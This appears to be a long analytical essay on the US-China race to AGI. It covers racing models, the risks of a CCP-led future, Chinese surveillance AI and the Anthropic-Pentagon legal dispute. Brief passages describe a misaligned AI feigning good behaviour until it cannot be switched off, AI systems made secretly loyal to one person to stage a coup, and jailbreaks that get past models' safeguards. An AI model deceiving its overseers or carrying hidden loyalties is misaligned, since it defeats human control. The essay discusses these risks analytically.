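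Suppose one team has a strength of 10 and another has 9, and each point of effort a team spends on safety reduces its speed by one point. If both spend 5 points on safety, the stronger team wins by 5 to 4. The weaker team can win by cutting its safety effort to 3, which raises its speed to 6. The stronger team then cuts its own effort to 3 and leads again by 7 to 6. The cuts continue until the weaker team spends nothing on safety and has a speed of 9. The stronger team can then spend only slightly less than 1 point on safety and still win, because its advantage in strength is 1 point.

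This partly supports the accelerationists, because it implies that a bigger lead allows more caution. But if both teams speed up equally, the lead stays the same and both are less careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams may take greater risks when they know more about each other's progress. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how many precautions it must drop to catch up. This is a problem for Kreps, who hopes that openness about progress would calm the race. Inspectors could still help by confirming that both sides were obeying the same safety rules, but they might make things worse if they reported only that the rival was a week behind.

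There is some evidence that competition already has this effect. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its alignment team, reportedly broke that promise, and later disbanded the team. However, its closest competitors were other American companies, so beating China would not have removed the pressure.

Roussel and colleagues make an important change to the older model by letting a loss of control cost more than victory is worth. Two states each choose to pause or race. Racing is faster but brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and ask how bad a loss of control has to be, compared with that, before a selfish state would pause. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these answers:

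| Situation | Pause if the rival also pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing, and the stronger side usually wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, and the result is less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's benefit, and the stronger side usually wins | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Suppose the loser gets nothing, the stronger side usually wins, and losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good. Each state would then pause if its rival did, but otherwise race. If losing control were less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, each would race whatever the other did, and if it were more than 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if the other continued. So in this model, a selfish state would stop alone only if its leaders were very frightened of losing control or very unsure that racing would help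 them win.

The model also produces the outcome that accelerationists fear most, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. Suppose the leader's advantage is twice the speed it gives up by pausing. In the setting where the stronger side usually wins and takes everything, the follower has about a 5 percent chance of winning if both pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to about 18 percent. For a follower that expects to get nothing otherwise, this may be worth the risk of catastrophe. The leader still wins about 82 percent of the time because a "pause" in this model means slower and safer development. A country that stopped all work while its rival continued would eventually lose its lead.

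Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since November 2023. But in their model only the fears of the leaders in Washington and Beijing matter, and a poll of Americans is weak evidence of what those leaders fear.

### Why a greater danger might not stop anyone

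Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, even a very great danger won't necessarily make both sides stop. Tan considers two countries that are close to launching an AGI. If the system is safe, whichever country launches first gets almost the whole prize. If it isn't safe, the catastrophe hurts both countries equally.

Let V be the value of the prize, D the cost of a catastrophe to each country, I the cost of launching and π the chance that the system is safe. If the loser gets nothing, the two countries can expect:

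- The country that launches gets πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The country that waits gets −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country launches or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. Launching is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

In an example with invented numbers, the prize is worth 10, a catastrophe −100 and the act of launching −1, and there is an 80 percent chance that the system is safe. A country that launches can expect −13 (8 − 20 − 1), while a country that waits as its rival launches can expect −20. Both would prefer that nobody launched, but each does better by launching first. If a catastrophe were worth −200, the results would be −33 and −40, and launching would still be better by 7. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. A smaller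 AI disaster that frightened everyone would therefore not stop the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if a country waits, its rival launches anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. If waiting meant that nobody launched, a country would get 0 by waiting and −13 by launching, so it would wait. Tan's conclusion is much darker than Katzke and Futerman's because they ask what countries should do while both can still hold back. Tan also notes that a country could take its time and work on safety if it were sure that its rival was far from launching, which supports Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead. But once the follower saw that the leader was about to finish, it might launch an unsafe system in desperation.

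An accelerationist might say that an American launch would be less dangerous because American developers are more careful. Tan includes this possibility, and it makes the race faster. Suppose Americans think their own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and the Chinese system only 80 percent. With the earlier numbers, America can expect −2 from launching and −20 from waiting, so its advantage from launching first grows from 7 to 18. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 200, the advantage would be 28. People who believe their side is safer therefore have more reason to hurry the more they fear a catastrophe. This may be a good reason to launch if they are right, but American and Chinese developers can each believe it about themselves, and at least one side must be wrong.

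Tan's main remedies are to make whoever launches an unsafe system pay heavily in advance and to share the prize. A country sure of receiving half the prize has no reason to launch first. In the example with equal safety, the two countries would wait until a launch was worthwhile for both combined only if the one that came second were sure of about 49 percent of the prize. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both propose that America share the benefits of AI after it has won. In Tan's model, that offer would slow the race only if Chinese leaders believed it before anyone launched.

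## Why a CCP lead might be bad for the world

In most of the games described so far, a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst score, but that score covers only the outcome for that country. Somebody in Jakarta or Nairobi would want to know how a world led by the CCP would turn out for everyone, including the 1.4 billion people in China.

OscarD wrote *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* partly because he distrusted his own preference for America. He has more American friends than Chinese ones and has spent more time in the United States, so he wondered whether he was just being selfish. He expects a future dominated by the CCP to be fairly comfortable but to miss most of the possible good, which is a milder forecast than most. He still prefers an American lead, partly because he thinks a Chinese one would make people more likely to lose control of AI.

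### Comfortable, but far from the best

OscarD argues that the usual complaints about the CCP are less decisive in the long run than they look today. Governments repress people because they are afraid of losing power. If a superintelligence made rebellion hopeless, for example because tiny drones could stop any violent attack, leaders might tolerate protests and criticism that they now punish. Central planning has usually produced less innovation than markets, but planning by a superintelligence might work about as well as a market, and it would probably avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign.

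He doubts some of this himself. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, even when nobody threatened them, and free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. It is also unclear why the state would look after people whose work it no longer needed. Some people expect a communist party to share the wealth from AI more equally than a few company owners would. OscarD thinks this is possible, but he worries that people without economic value would need political power to protect their interests, and Chinese citizens would have none.

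OscarD's argument about minorities is harder to accept. He calls the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans deeply tragic, but expects it to make up a tiny part of a future with trillions of people, nearly all of them culturally Han Chinese. He expects so few minorities partly because the state may have assimilated them by force. He may be right about the numbers, but this reasoning makes the persecution look less serious partly because it succeeded. He acknowledges that anyone who values human rights or diversity for their own sake will judge such a future more harshly.

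OscarD's main objection to a CCP-led future is that it could stop moral progress. Over recent centuries, people have gradually learned to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. A government that had made its values permanent in 1700 would probably have made slavery permanent too. OscarD assumes that we are also making moral mistakes, and that a very good future would look very different from anything we now imagine. If a few Party leaders held all the power, they could prevent people from finding and correcting those mistakes. He thinks the gap between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be astronomically large in a civilisation spread across many planets.

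This argument doesn't favor Americans, but it gives enormous weight to people who don't exist yet. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could accept its whole forecast and still conclude that a CCP lead would be tolerable.

The size of the harm also depends on how far the Party's power would reach. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, separates several fears about a Chinese victory: that China might overthrow Western governments, that it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, or that it might become too strong for anyone to overthrow. He thinks the fear of conquest is unfounded because China is not an aggressive nation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about the ideologies behind history's worst atrocities, also allows that China's territorial aims may stop at places it claims on historical grounds, such as Taiwan,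 though this is uncertain.

If Panickssery is right, most of the world would escape the worst of it. But about one person in six lives in China, and they count in an impartial argument. The larger loss OscarD describes would occur only if the Party controlled most of humanity's future, not just China's.

### What the Party already does with AI

The best evidence of how the Party would use powerful AI is how it uses AI now. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The party's AI*, using procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and their own tests of Chinese models. They did the work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments.

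In Shanghai, the police, prosecutors and courts share a platform called the 206 System, built by the Chinese company iFlyTek. It advises officials on whether to arrest a suspect and estimates how dangerous the suspect is to society. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave defendants the final recommendation but did not fully explain the data or the model behind it.

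Shanghai's prosecutors also have a newer system, based on language models, that recommends sentences. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. The same happens if the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor disagrees. In both cases, the software makes it more work for prosecutors to be lenient than to be harsh, which is a small version of what people fear from automated repression.

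Chinese state media reported that China had more than 100 "smart prisons" by August 2023. At one in Guangzhou, the cameras used for roll call flagged inmates who seemed angry, and a psychologist then intervened.

Some of the newest work targets ethnic minorities. DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly, because too few people speak these languages to make improving the models profitable. But Ryan and colleagues found that a laboratory the education ministry set up in Beijing in 2023 is developing models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory plans to use them in a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion. It also plans to monitor posts from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, so people who have left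 China could also come under this surveillance.

OpenAI has caught people who seem to work for the Chinese state asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when certain people travelled. Another user wanted publicity material for a tool that would search Western social media for political, ethnic and religious content. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described another group, probably in China, who asked for help with designing monitoring systems and assessing the risks from protests.

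In a case from February 2026, an account linked to Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to undermine support for Japan's prime minister, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the wider campaign "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists it under the name "Cyber Special Operations".

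These cases are better evidence of what officials want than of what they have. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used the Uyghur warning system or the social media tool, and the two users had asked ChatGPT only for help with plans and promotional material. Two other users tried to identify the funders of an X account critical of the Chinese government and the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT gave them only public information. The activity OpenAI described in 2025 also looked like the work of individuals rather than a large official programme.

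A sceptic can add that AI has so far changed the scale of repression more than its nature. Ryan and colleagues say the threats in the courts are "of a greater degree, not type". AI censorship systems can delete a banned post within seconds, but companies still hire human reviewers because the software misses coded political jokes and new slang. Other countries also use AI in their courts. Brazil has more than 140 such programs, and an American system for predicting reoffending showed serious racial disparities. Ryan and colleagues answer that such harms in democracies usually come from neglect, while in China the state intends them. In Xinjiang, early policing software wrongly marked some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question.

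Since 2023, better AI has made censorship cheaper, and small companies that previously could not afford advanced tools have begun to use them. This counts against OscarD's hope that a secure Party would relax, because control has so far increased as it became cheaper. That could still change if leaders came to believe that nobody could remove them.

### Could one-party rule last forever?

Dictatorships usually change when a leader dies, an army loses a war or someone in the government starts reforms. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that popular protest has not brought down the most totalitarian governments. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Protesters helped end communist rule in Eastern Europe around 1989, but Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun reforms in Moscow.

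Powerful AI could close off each of these routes. Better surveillance would help a government find reformers before they gained support. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the danger of foreign invasion. Advanced medicine might even let a ruler live indefinitely, leaving no successor to change course in the way Mao's successors did in China.

A dictatorship backed by AGI might not be permanent. Many harsh governments have softened over several decades, and this one might too, as long as people survive and keep making decisions. To be permanent, it would also need its AI systems to stay loyal to the right people. Members of the Party might use the systems against one another, which could lead to permanent rule by one man or a struggle that destroyed the Party.

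Nobody knows how strong these reasons for hope would be once AI could do the work of soldiers, police and censors. But OscarD's argument depends more on the permanence of Party rule than on any other premise. If the Party ruled for 80 years and then gave way to something better, humanity would lose 80 years of moral progress. That would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but small compared with losing the whole future.

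### Who would be open to new moral ideas?

OscarD's evidence that a CCP-led future would produce less moral progress is mostly his own impression. He thinks most moral innovation in recent centuries began in the West and spread to China later, if at all, and that Western universities do much better work in moral philosophy. The theories he finds most convincing are also more popular in the West. They include utilitarianism, which judges actions by how they affect everyone's welfare, and longtermism, which gives great importance to the distant future.

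A person in Nairobi could fairly object that this measures China by how many people there agree with OscarD. It also leaves out a lot of Chinese history. Marxism came to China from Europe, but in the fifth century BC, more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians, the Mohists began teaching a morality very close to the impartial one OscarD favours. They judged policies by whether everyone benefited and told people to care for strangers as they cared for their own families.

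He has a better argument that doesn't require readers to share his philosophy. If there are moral truths we haven't found, they will probably look strange to us, as the equality of women would have looked to most people in 1500. A society in which many people can argue for strange ideas is more likely to find them. And if there is no moral truth, open debate is still more likely to produce a result that most people can accept.

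China's rules for AI provide stronger evidence for this premise than its philosophy departments do. Chinese regulations require AI systems to follow "core socialist values" and forbid them from producing anything that might encourage subversion or harm the national image. According to Ryan and colleagues, a national standard issued in 2025 tells developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test each model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. If AI systems eventually do much of humanity's thinking, rules like these could prevent new moral ideas from occurring to anyone.

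OscarD uses Taiwan to show that he objects to China's system of government rather than its culture. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions, and he thinks it does far better on pluralism and new moral ideas. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Taiwan also differs from China in size and history, but it is evidence against the claim that Chinese culture is incompatible with an open society.

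Taiwan's history also shows that one-party rule can end. The island was a one-party state under martial law until 1987, and it held its first direct presidential election in 1996. A government with an AI police force might never have needed to make those concessions.

OscarD mentions that China came last among 24 large countries in charitable giving, at 0.03 percent of its economy compared with 1.44 percent in the United States. He rightly gives this little weight. Many Chinese people expect families and the government to do what charities do elsewhere, and scandals involving the Red Cross have made some of them reluctant to donate.

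### Animals and digital minds

The future may contain far more animals than people, as well as enormous numbers of digital minds, meaning computer systems that can have experiences. If such systems can suffer, the attitude toward them of whoever is in charge could matter more than anything else in this comparison.

OscarD thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, and perhaps later to digital minds, but he adds that America's factory farms are awful, so the difference may be small. He offers almost no evidence about digital minds, and it would be hard to find any, because no government has yet had to decide how to treat a large population of them. This premise therefore raises the stakes but is weak evidence about which side would do better. The more general argument from open debate also applies here, because animals and digital minds can't campaign for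 themselves and need people who are free to do it for them.

### A survey about hell

A reader of OscarD's essay objected that the West also has more believers in some of the ideas he would find most horrifying, such as eternal divine punishment. That belief could be very dangerous if a government had the technology to build a hell for its enemies. A researcher who co-wrote *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* replied with a survey that suggested the opposite.

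The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the answers of the 1,084 who passed their quality checks. They asked whether people should create hell if it doesn't exist, whether the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether respondents would create such a system themselves. To exclude people who agreed without much thought, they counted only those who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and who said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this.

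| Statement endorsed | United States, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

In the discussion of OscarD's essay, the researcher gave figures of about 16 to 19 percent for China and 10 to 14 percent for the United States. This put China near the bottom of its group but still above the United States, even though most Chinese people are atheists or agnostics.

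There are good reasons to doubt this difference is real. About two thirds of the original participants failed the checks, and many of the rest gave inconsistent answers. One reader noticed that, in the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain. After filtering, that figure fell to 10 percent of humanity, which suggests many people had answered carelessly. The researchers say the main results hardly changed when they made the checks weaker or stricter.

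Recruitment is another problem. The Chinese respondents came through a service called Positly, while in Britain and the United States the researchers also used Prolific. Among Americans, 39 percent of those from Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent of those from Positly. Some of the gap between China and the United States may therefore be due to the use of different recruitment services. The researchers also suspect that many people read a question about punishing evil people simply as a chance to say that evil is bad.

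Even a perfect survey of the Chinese public would be little help in predicting a CCP-led future, because the public doesn't choose the Party's leaders or policies. The survey is therefore a poor reason to fear China more than America, though it is a reason to stop assuming that this danger comes mainly from Western religion.

### Safety work in Chinese laboratories

OscarD also thinks that humanity would be less likely to survive the development of superintelligence if China led it. Most research on misaligned AI has come from the West, and he believes that fewer people in China understand the problem well. He accepts that much of this gap exists because the West leads in AI research generally, so if China had taken the lead, it might also have caught up on safety.

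According to Anthropic, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests in 2025, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also cites a test by the American government's AI testing centre, which used a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. In April 2026, independent testers found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was also much less likely than the best American models to refuse CBRN-related requests. Chinese companies often release their models as open-weight, which allows anyone to remove the safeguards.

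Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on their chips, so it has an interest in making them look bad. A laboratory might also run unpublished tests. More importantly, these figures mostly concern misuse. They show that criminals could get more help from the Chinese models, which is already a serious problem, but not whether Chinese engineers would notice a much more capable model pursuing its own goals, or whether they would stop if they did.

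Training a model to avoid forbidden subjects might also teach it to deceive people, as some critics worry, but there is little sign so far that censored Chinese models lie more skilfully than others. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is withholding information, much as an American model does when someone asks how to make drugs.

OscarD's other reason for concern is that China is currently behind. If it took the lead, the lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would then hurry. The danger would come from the closeness of the race rather than from anything about the CCP, so a narrow American lead would be dangerous too. The Chinese government might bring its developers together in one project, which could reduce competition among them and leave more time for safety, but OscarD thinks this effect would be fairly weak.

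### Would the Party be quicker to stop a dangerous AI?

The most interesting argument for a Chinese lead is based on the Party's worst quality, its fear of losing power. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leadership, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that the Party is terrified that a foreign enemy or one of its own members will use AI to take that power away. It therefore wants a way to stop everything if necessary.

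Shih summarises a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who would probably oversee any large Chinese AGI project, as saying that China should invest in AI but should not go all out without knowing "what the brakes are". Shih expects the Party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, to stop it if something goes wrong. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can already shut down its AI, because every large Chinese internet company has such a team. By contrast, he thinks nearly all American companies are trying to reach AGI as quickly as they can.

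Someone who expects superintelligence to be very hard to control could conclude that China should lead, because the CCP cares so much about staying in power. The Party would see an AI that nobody controls as a threat to its rule. Its motives might be deplorable, but they would give it a reason to protect everyone else from the same AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, reportedly came back from China thinking it was more likely than America to act on the danger of an AI takeover. He had met a member of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, who took that danger very seriously.

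However, the Party designed its controls for emergencies unlike a misaligned AI. When Patel asked what would make someone pull the plug at DeepSeek, Shih's example was a flood of material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. A censor can see that happening, but a misaligned AI might behave perfectly, produce no forbidden content and wait to act until nobody could switch it off. The people with the power to stop it would have to understand AI well enough to recognise this much less obvious danger.

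Anyone who noticed a problem with an AI would also have to be willing to report it. Authoritarian governments are often bad at hearing unwelcome news, because officials who report a problem may get the blame for it. Before the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet authorities kept quiet about known faults in the type of reactor that exploded. In Wuhan in January 2020, the police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. About three weeks later, the government closed off the city. It was able and willing to take drastic action, but it had punished one of the people who could have warned it to act sooner. If an AI were improving quickly, a three-week delay might be too long.

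An engineer in a Chinese laboratory who found something alarming would have to tell the Party privately and hope that the right person listened. An American engineer could go to the newspapers, although that wouldn't guarantee that anybody acted. Shih thinks China's leaders have one advantage here, because experts talk to them all the time. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* also rates China's governing class as far more intelligent than America's. But Shih adds that Xi trusts some senior officials enough to keep them in their jobs after they have done badly, perhaps because they depend on him so completely. That dependence is worrying because one of these officials may have to tell Xi that China's most important project has to stop.

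Competition would make this even harder. After DeepSeek's success, the Party encouraged companies to adopt AI as fast as possible, and Shih agrees that it wants to invest heavily in the technology. If Chinese leaders believed that America was about to overtake them, they would have to choose which of two threats to their power to address, and the American one might seem more real.

Shih's argument may reassure us about a loss of control, but it also gives us a reason to fear lock-in. If the Party learned how to keep a superintelligence under control, it would have the obedient machine it needs to stay in power permanently, and the more effective its controls were, the greater that danger would be.

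Whether greater Chinese caution would outweigh the harm of CCP rule depends on how bad a CCP-led future would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open and flourishing future is worth 100, a future without human control is worth 0, and the Party has a 90 percent chance of keeping control of its AI. A less careful rival has a 50 percent chance, but would produce the flourishing future if it succeeded, so its project has an expected value of 50. If a CCP-led future is worth 60, the Party's project has an expected value of 54, and an impartial person should narrowly prefer it. If OscarD is right that such a future would miss most of what is possible, and it is worth only 10, the expected value falls to 9. On his view, even a very large Chinese advantage in caution would not make up for what the Party did afterwards. But the example assumes that the rival would use its success well.

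## Whether an American lead would be better

A bad future under the CCP is a reason to want America ahead only if an American-led future would be better, and that depends on who in America would hold the power. It might be whoever is president when AGI arrives, the heads of two or three companies, or the whole political system, in which Congress, courts and voters can overrule presidents and companies. People who argue for an American lead usually have the political system in mind, but AGI could help a president or a company head escape those checks.

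### How a few people could take power

Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a plotter with enough AI systems could stage a coup without willing soldiers or officials.

A president could prepare for a coup openly, because as commander-in-chief he could reasonably ask that military robots obey his orders. Suppose the army buys robots in a hurry as tension with a rival rises. Their makers have trained them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody has settled what they should do when the two conflict. Some might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse. A partly automated army could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other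 units stayed out of the way.

The head of an AI company would have to work in secret. He could replace his engineers with AI systems that answer only to him, and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him as well. Each generation would pass this loyalty on until the army bought robots that shared it. Inspectors might miss the hidden loyalty, especially if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

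People with exclusive access to the best AI might not need loyal systems inside the army. They could hack its robots, or develop new weapons without human staff who might warn the public. They could also weaken a democracy gradually, using AI to produce propaganda, plan political strategy and find gaps in the constitution.

Much of this is not yet possible. No army could replace its soldiers with robots today, and Forethought conceded in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a major model without anybody noticing. The gradual route doesn't require robots, so it may become possible first.

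A race with China makes several of these steps easier. It gives the army a reason to deploy robots before anyone has tested them properly, and the government a reason to put the best developers into one secret project. Forethought advises governments to avoid such a project unless they need it to reduce other risks. It also warns that whoever seized power in the leading country might effectively control the rest of the world, perhaps permanently. A coup in America would therefore matter more to people in other countries if America had a long lead.

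The proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. Contracts with the government could also forbid certain uses. The American government tried to remove one of these protections in 2026. A powerful leader could remove many of them, but doing so would take effort and might alert people.

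### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

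Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to fight without human control. It also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing laws.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei and his colleagues that their concerns were "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

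Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The government had previously used the supply-chain label only against companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Officials had argued largely that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door, but they backed away from this once it was clear that the company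 had no such access. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the other law. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that a model with too many constraints might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk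 the law covers.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and was still waiting for an answer in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

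This case gives some support to people who trust American institutions. A company refused a demand from the Pentagon, sued the government and won in one of two courts. The judge made officials produce their reasons, which amounted to a four-page memorandum. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, from retired senior officers, and from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson, so the judges did not simply follow party lines. It is very hard to imagine a Chinese company taking the army to court over surveillance and winning.

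But the case also shows how weak these checks might be. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Even if Anthropic won every appeal, the Pentagon could buy a model from someone else for autonomous weapons. In January Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use". In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

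The appeals court was also reluctant to interfere during a war. In April it refused to suspend the designation, arguing that judges should not manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". If American officials came to see competition with China as a permanent emergency, judges might always be reluctant to overrule them.

Katsas's worry about models that shut down is reasonable, and it raises a problem for anyone who wants AI soldiers that can refuse illegal orders, because a commander may not be able to tell a refusal from a malfunction. If the Pentagon treats restrictions as a security risk, companies will have less reason to sell it an AI that would refuse to help with a coup.

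It is also fair to object that nobody elected Amodei, and that someone who fears powerful companies should not want one of them to decide how a country defends itself. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, so it was claiming a right to refuse a sale, which is much less than a right to tell the Pentagon what to do. Neither court had to decide whether America should allow autonomous weapons or AI surveillance. Congress could settle that by law, and the limits would then apply to every supplier instead of depending on one company's principles.

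### How America looks from outside

One of Anthropic's two restrictions prohibits the mass surveillance of Americans, but not of Indonesians or Kenyans. American courts and elections also protect Americans much better than they protect anyone else, so their existence does not show how an American superintelligence would treat foreigners.

Sceptics can point to America's current use of AI abroad. Fox News reported that the American military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, and says that humans make the final decisions. Defenders of America can answer that spying on foreign governments and fighting wars are different from policing the opinions of one's own citizens, and that China also spies abroad. That is true, but the difference may not reassure Iranians who live near targets.

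In the discussion of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one commenter argued that the gains from fifty years of American growth had gone mainly to the very rich, and that the CCP would share the wealth from AGI more fairly. The commenter thought fair distribution was at least a hundred times as important as free speech. Another replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and would rather spend money on industry and military strength than on helping consumers. China's official figures also show income inequality not far below America's.

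Somebody in Nairobi might learn more from foreign aid, because both governments spend most of their money on their own people. In 2003 President George W. Bush started an AIDS programme that has saved millions of lives, most of them in Africa. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, which had managed most American foreign aid, so a patient in Nairobi whose life the programme had saved could have lost her clinic.

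The sceptics can also point to world opinion. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, by Ray, Vigers and Ritter, describes surveys in which the polling company Gallup asked people in more than 130 countries in 2025 whether they approved of each power's leadership. Net approval is the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
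| Approval in the median country | 36% | 31% |
| Net approval in the median country | −1 | −15 |
| Countries where it leads the other by at least 10 points of net approval | 54% | 16% |

China's lead in approval was the widest Gallup had recorded in nearly 20 years, and it came more from America's fall than from China's rise. Approval of American leadership fell by 39 points in Germany and by 14 points, to 21 percent, across NATO, America's main military alliance, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*. These surveys took place before the war with Iran and before America withdrew from 66 international organisations in January 2026.

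The poll is weak evidence that the world would prefer a Chinese superintelligence. It asked people about their current leaders, and it gave a country of one million people the same weight as a country of one billion. The countries that lean most strongly toward China, including Russia and Pakistan, do so more out of dislike for America than enthusiasm for China. In 45 percent of countries, more people disapproved than approved of each power, and many of these people would probably prefer that neither dominate them. But the results are evidence against assuming that the rest of the world wants America to win.

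### Would the system outlast the president?

Someone who favours an American lead can answer many of these complaints by distinguishing an administration from a political system. Approval of American leadership was 49 percent in 2009, under Barack Obama, and 30 percent in the first and last years of Trump's first term. China's rating has moved much less. Foreign approval of America seems to depend on who is president, and Americans can choose a different one. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that America will have a couple of chances to change direction radically before anyone locks in the long-term future, while China might have none.

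Distinguishing a political system from its leaders can also become a way to excuse the system. If a system keeps producing leaders who frighten other countries, those countries may reasonably blame the system. Some policies also survive changes of government, such as the embargo on Cuba, which presidents of both parties have maintained since 1962.

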